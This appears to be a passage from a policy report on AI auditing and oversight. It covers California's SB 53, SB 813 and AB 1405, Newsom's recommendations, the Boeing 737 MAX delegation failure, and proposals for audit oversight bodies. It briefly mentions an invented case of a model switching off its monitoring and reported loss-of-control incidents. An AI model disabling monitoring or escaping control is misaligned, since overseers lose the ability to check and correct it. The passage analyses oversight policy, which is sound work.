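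A signatory can skip outside evaluation if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. Because so few evaluators are available, companies may be able to claim the second exemption honestly. SB 53 doesn't require outside evaluation. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits, which would have started in 2030, to address opponents' concerns. SB 53's penalty is also small for the largest firms. A company with $20 billion in revenue would risk at most $1 million per violation in California, compared with up to $600 million under the EU's Act.

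*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment think tank, makes the case for letting companies write their own rules. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad policies, but harm may occur while they wait for good evidence. California's SB 53 addresses this by relying on companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims. This approach dates from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Singer and colleagues expect California to need stronger rules later and want SB 53 to produce the evidence for them.

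This approach works best when a company has made a specific promise. If the developer in the invented case had written that it would rerun any test in which a model switched off its monitoring, it could be fined under SB 53 for skipping the rerun. If the framework required only "appropriate investigation", two days of work would probably be enough to comply. The law therefore gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. SB 53 limits this by requiring a framework to address certain topics, such as thresholds and the use of outside assessments, but it does not specify how strict the thresholds must be.

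The reporting duty also has a gap. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury, and the break-ins of July 2026 injured nobody. In September, the California Governor's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) asked officials how to widen the definition to cover the recently reported cases.

### Approved verifiers and registered auditors

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 allows California's Government Operations Agency to designate some auditors as independent verification organisations, which the California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft called "super-auditors". AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. The table draws on the statutes as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

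| | SB 813: verification organisations | AB 1405: registered auditors |
|---|---|---|
| **Who qualifies** | An auditor with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, suitable staff and stated methods | Any auditor that supplies the required information and pays a yearly fee |
| **Duties** | Report each year to the agency and the legislature on methods, funding and governance | Follow recognised standards where they exist, give the client a signed report, keep records for ten years |
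| **Conflicts of interest** | Fees at market rates and never tied to results, no operational or management dependence on the client | No auditing of one's own work, no job talks with the client during an audit, nobody who held a relevant job there in the past 12 months |
| **Penalties** | Suspension or loss of the designation | Removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General, with no set fine |
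| **Deadline in the statute** | Criteria by 1 January 2028 | Register by 1 January 2029, when unregistered audits become unlawful |
| **Deadline in the executive order** | 1 May 2027 | Register by 1 December 2027, with the ban's date unchanged |

From 2029, nobody may sell or carry out a covered audit without registering, so registration will have some of the force of a licence. An applicant must list any certificates it holds, describe itself in up to 500 words and file its operating procedure, but it does not have to pass an exam or show the state a sample of its work. A careless firm could meet these requirements. The agency could remove the firm later, but only after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem.

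The ban covers only audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A review of whether a developer followed its safety framework would probably count, because SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks. A research group that measures a model's hacking ability out of scientific interest probably would not need to register.

AB 1405 requires an auditor to describe what it could not assess and any material gaps in its access, so that a narrow audit doesn't look complete. But the report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. Under the White House accord, an auditor hired in December might help write the standards it later checks. AB 1405 would prevent this by banning auditors from auditing their own work. An earlier version of the bill barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final version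 bars this only during the audit.

The legislature cut more from SB 813. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an early version would have let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify models. If a certified model hurt somebody, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Developers would have had a strong reason to seek certification and to choose the most lenient certifier. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a claim, which is close to how Hand treated custom in the T.J. Hooper case.

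Without that legal protection, SB 813 gives developers little reason to take part. It states that nobody has to hire a verifier or undergo an audit to develop or sell AI in California. A designation may still help an auditor win clients, and a developer could show a jury a favourable report from a demanding verifier.

Business groups thought the register was premature. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that there were no objective standards for judging AI auditors, so a register could spread unreliable audits and distrust. Britain's government similarly worried about regulating the profession too early. The objection is fair for 2026, but the law also lets the agency collect information on auditors' methods and complaints about them, which would help anyone trying to write a standard.

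Cost may be a bigger difficulty. The Senate Committee on Appropriations estimated in *AB 1405* (2025) that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run. If the register cost $5 million a year and 100 auditors joined, annual fees would have to average $50,000 to cover it. A large accounting firm could easily pay that, but a university group might drop out. The law caps fees at the register's reasonable costs but doesn't require fees to cover all of them, so the legislature could subsidise small auditors.

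### From optional to compulsory checks

Newsom's executive order also directed officials to consider compulsory checks, including verifiers placed inside every large developer, outside verification of companies' frameworks and risk assessments, and a "kill switch" for frontier models. Four experts advised the officials: Jason Goldman, a former White House digital officer; Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, who had complained about companies' loose use of the term "red-teaming".

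The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. As summarised in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they would:

- have the state, and no longer the companies, set baseline safety standards;
- require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment;
- expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency;
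- give the state power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input.

The first of these would replace the central idea of SB 53. A developer could no longer satisfy the law by keeping a weak promise, but officials would have to write standards for technology that changes every few months. The announcement promises "mandatory ongoing third-party oversight" but doesn't specify whether the verifiers would work on site.

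Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide what happens to the recommendations. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) describes a bill that would station independent auditors inside the leading companies. Even on the faster schedule, the agency has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for designating verifiers, so a law that took effect sooner would have to rely on auditors the state had not yet assessed.

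Illinois's SB 315 requires frontier developers to have an independent audit every year and sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing the results, according to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. California has a system for vetting auditors but does not require developers to hire them. A developer that operates in both states could use an auditor vetted under California's system for its Illinois audit if the auditor met Illinois's rules. Virginia's HB 797 calls for a legislative commission to recommend how to license AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. New York has adopted a law on safety frameworks modelled on California's SB 53.

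Congress has passed no comparable law. Transformer described three main proposals in early December: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, arrange model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies.

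Any of these laws could require more testing than people know how to do. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the think tank Center for Democracy and Technology, points out that it remains very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Lawmakers are also still learning about auditors' conflicts of interest, Johnson (2026) reported for CalMatters in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*. More than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September asking for standards of independence.

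### How delegated checking failed at Boeing

American aviation shows how badly this kind of arrangement can go wrong. For decades, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let employees of aircraft manufacturers do part of its certification work. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, about 1,500 of its employees had this authority, and the FAA office that supervised them had about 45 staff. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these employees, 39 per cent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

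The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could push its nose down. Boeing first told the FAA that MCAS would move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. It later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and important FAA officials either did not learn of the change or did not understand what it meant. The software also relied on a single sensor. Two Boeing pilots misled the FAA group that decided how much training airline crews would need, and the manuals left MCAS out. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

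The people checking the aircraft worked for Boeing, which wanted it approved. California's laws avoid this weakness by requiring outside auditors, although the client still chooses and pays them. The other two failures are harder to avoid in AI. Boeing changed the software after regulators had formed a view of it, and AI developers change their software all the time. Each FAA supervisor also had more than 30 Boeing employees to watch, and California's agency could end up in a similar position. Based on the cost estimates in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the register's whole budget would pay for at most five to ten moderately thorough audits.

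Regulators delegate because doing the work themselves would be expensive. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that taking back all the delegated work would require roughly 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion a year. Flying also became much safer during decades when delegation was in place, so delegation by itself can't explain the 737 MAX crashes.

The shortage of expertise is more severe in AI. Few people work on outside testing, and some of them move between companies and government. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic and another has joined the California emergency office that receives incident reports under SB 53. Such moves bring knowledge into government, but a regulator that depends on them may hesitate to offend the companies where its staff expect to work next.

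After the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers' employees, but a 2020 law gave the agency a say in which individuals receive this authority and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work. An AI regulator could likewise leave most testing to others, provided it had enough skilled staff to repeat some of the tests and developers had to tell it about any important change to a model before release.

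### Who should oversee the auditors?

California's agency will be able to remove a bad auditor if somebody reports the auditor. Several proposals would go further by creating a body to look for bad audits, write better methods or choose the auditors.

The closest precedent is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron's auditor had approved misleading accounts. The board inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies and at least every three years if they audit fewer, and it can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. Listed companies fund the board through a compulsory levy, so an audit firm can't cut its budget. In its 2023 inspections, the board judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinion in 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed. The rate across all audits is probably lower,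 because the board picks many audits that look risky, but someone reading the auditor's signed opinion could not have seen any of these failures.

In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), Manheim and colleagues proposed a different body, a permanent board that would keep revising auditing methods. They argued that one-off standards would multiply, contradict one another and go out of date. In the summer of 2026, such a board could have told auditors within weeks to check whether a harness kept a model's reasoning. It would not by itself catch an auditor who ignored the advice. Its members would also need recent experience of frontier models, which most of them could get only from the companies. SB 813 builds a modest version of this board into its working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Competitors may stop one another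 from writing rules that suit a single firm, though they could still agree on rules that are easy for all of them.

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit, so companies would not choose their own. This proposal is the closest to the arrangement that made pollution auditors in Gujarat more honest.

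| Body | Who pays | Protection against capture | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Oversight board for audit firms** | A compulsory levy on audited companies | Inspects audits and can punish firms, with a budget that clients can't withhold | Its inspectors may hope to work for the firms |
| **Audit standards board** | Ideally a levy; accounting's equivalent relied partly on voluntary contributions until 2002 | Mixed membership and open revision of methods | Can't punish a careless auditor, and needs the companies' expertise |
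| **Public clearinghouse** | Fees from companies that opt in | Assigns auditors, so leniency wins no business | Companies that fear a strict audit can stay out |

Opt-in fees are the weakest part of the clearinghouse plan. The chemical firms that joined Responsible Care polluted more than average, because membership was cheap and improved their reputation. A strict clearinghouse could have the reverse problem and attract only the developers with the least to hide. Its budget would also depend on keeping them. A compulsory levy would solve both problems, but it would require a law, which companies would fight harder than an opt-in fee.

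Public control also carries a risk of partisan influence. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies more open to such influence, and partly for that reason they want Congress to place private auditors under government oversight. Private auditors could preserve technical judgement when an agency's leadership changes. But if the White House could influence who ran the clearinghouse, it could also influence which auditor a friendly or unfriendly company received. Assigning auditors by lot from a qualified list would make that harder, provided the list was long enough to make the draw hard to predict.

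Even a well-funded overseer can leak confidential information to the firms it inspects. Between 2015 and 2017, staff at the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board told KPMG which of its audits the board planned to inspect. Some of those involved had moved from the board to KPMG or hoped to. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. A one- or two-year ban on moving between an overseer and the firms it inspects would reduce the temptation to leak, but in AI it would also keep some of the few qualified people out of work they are good at. A government could pay them during the gap, which would cost little compared with a failed audit.

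Surprise rechecks cost less than watching every audit, but they work only if auditors can't predict them. If an overseer chose one audit in five at random and repeated the main tests, an auditor who falsified four reports in a year would have a 59 per cent chance of having at least one of them rechecked (1 − 0.8⁴). If the overseer chose one audit in 20, the chance would fall to about 19 per cent. The overseer would need a stored copy of the model exactly as the auditor tested it, so a law that creates rechecks would also have to require developers to keep that copy.
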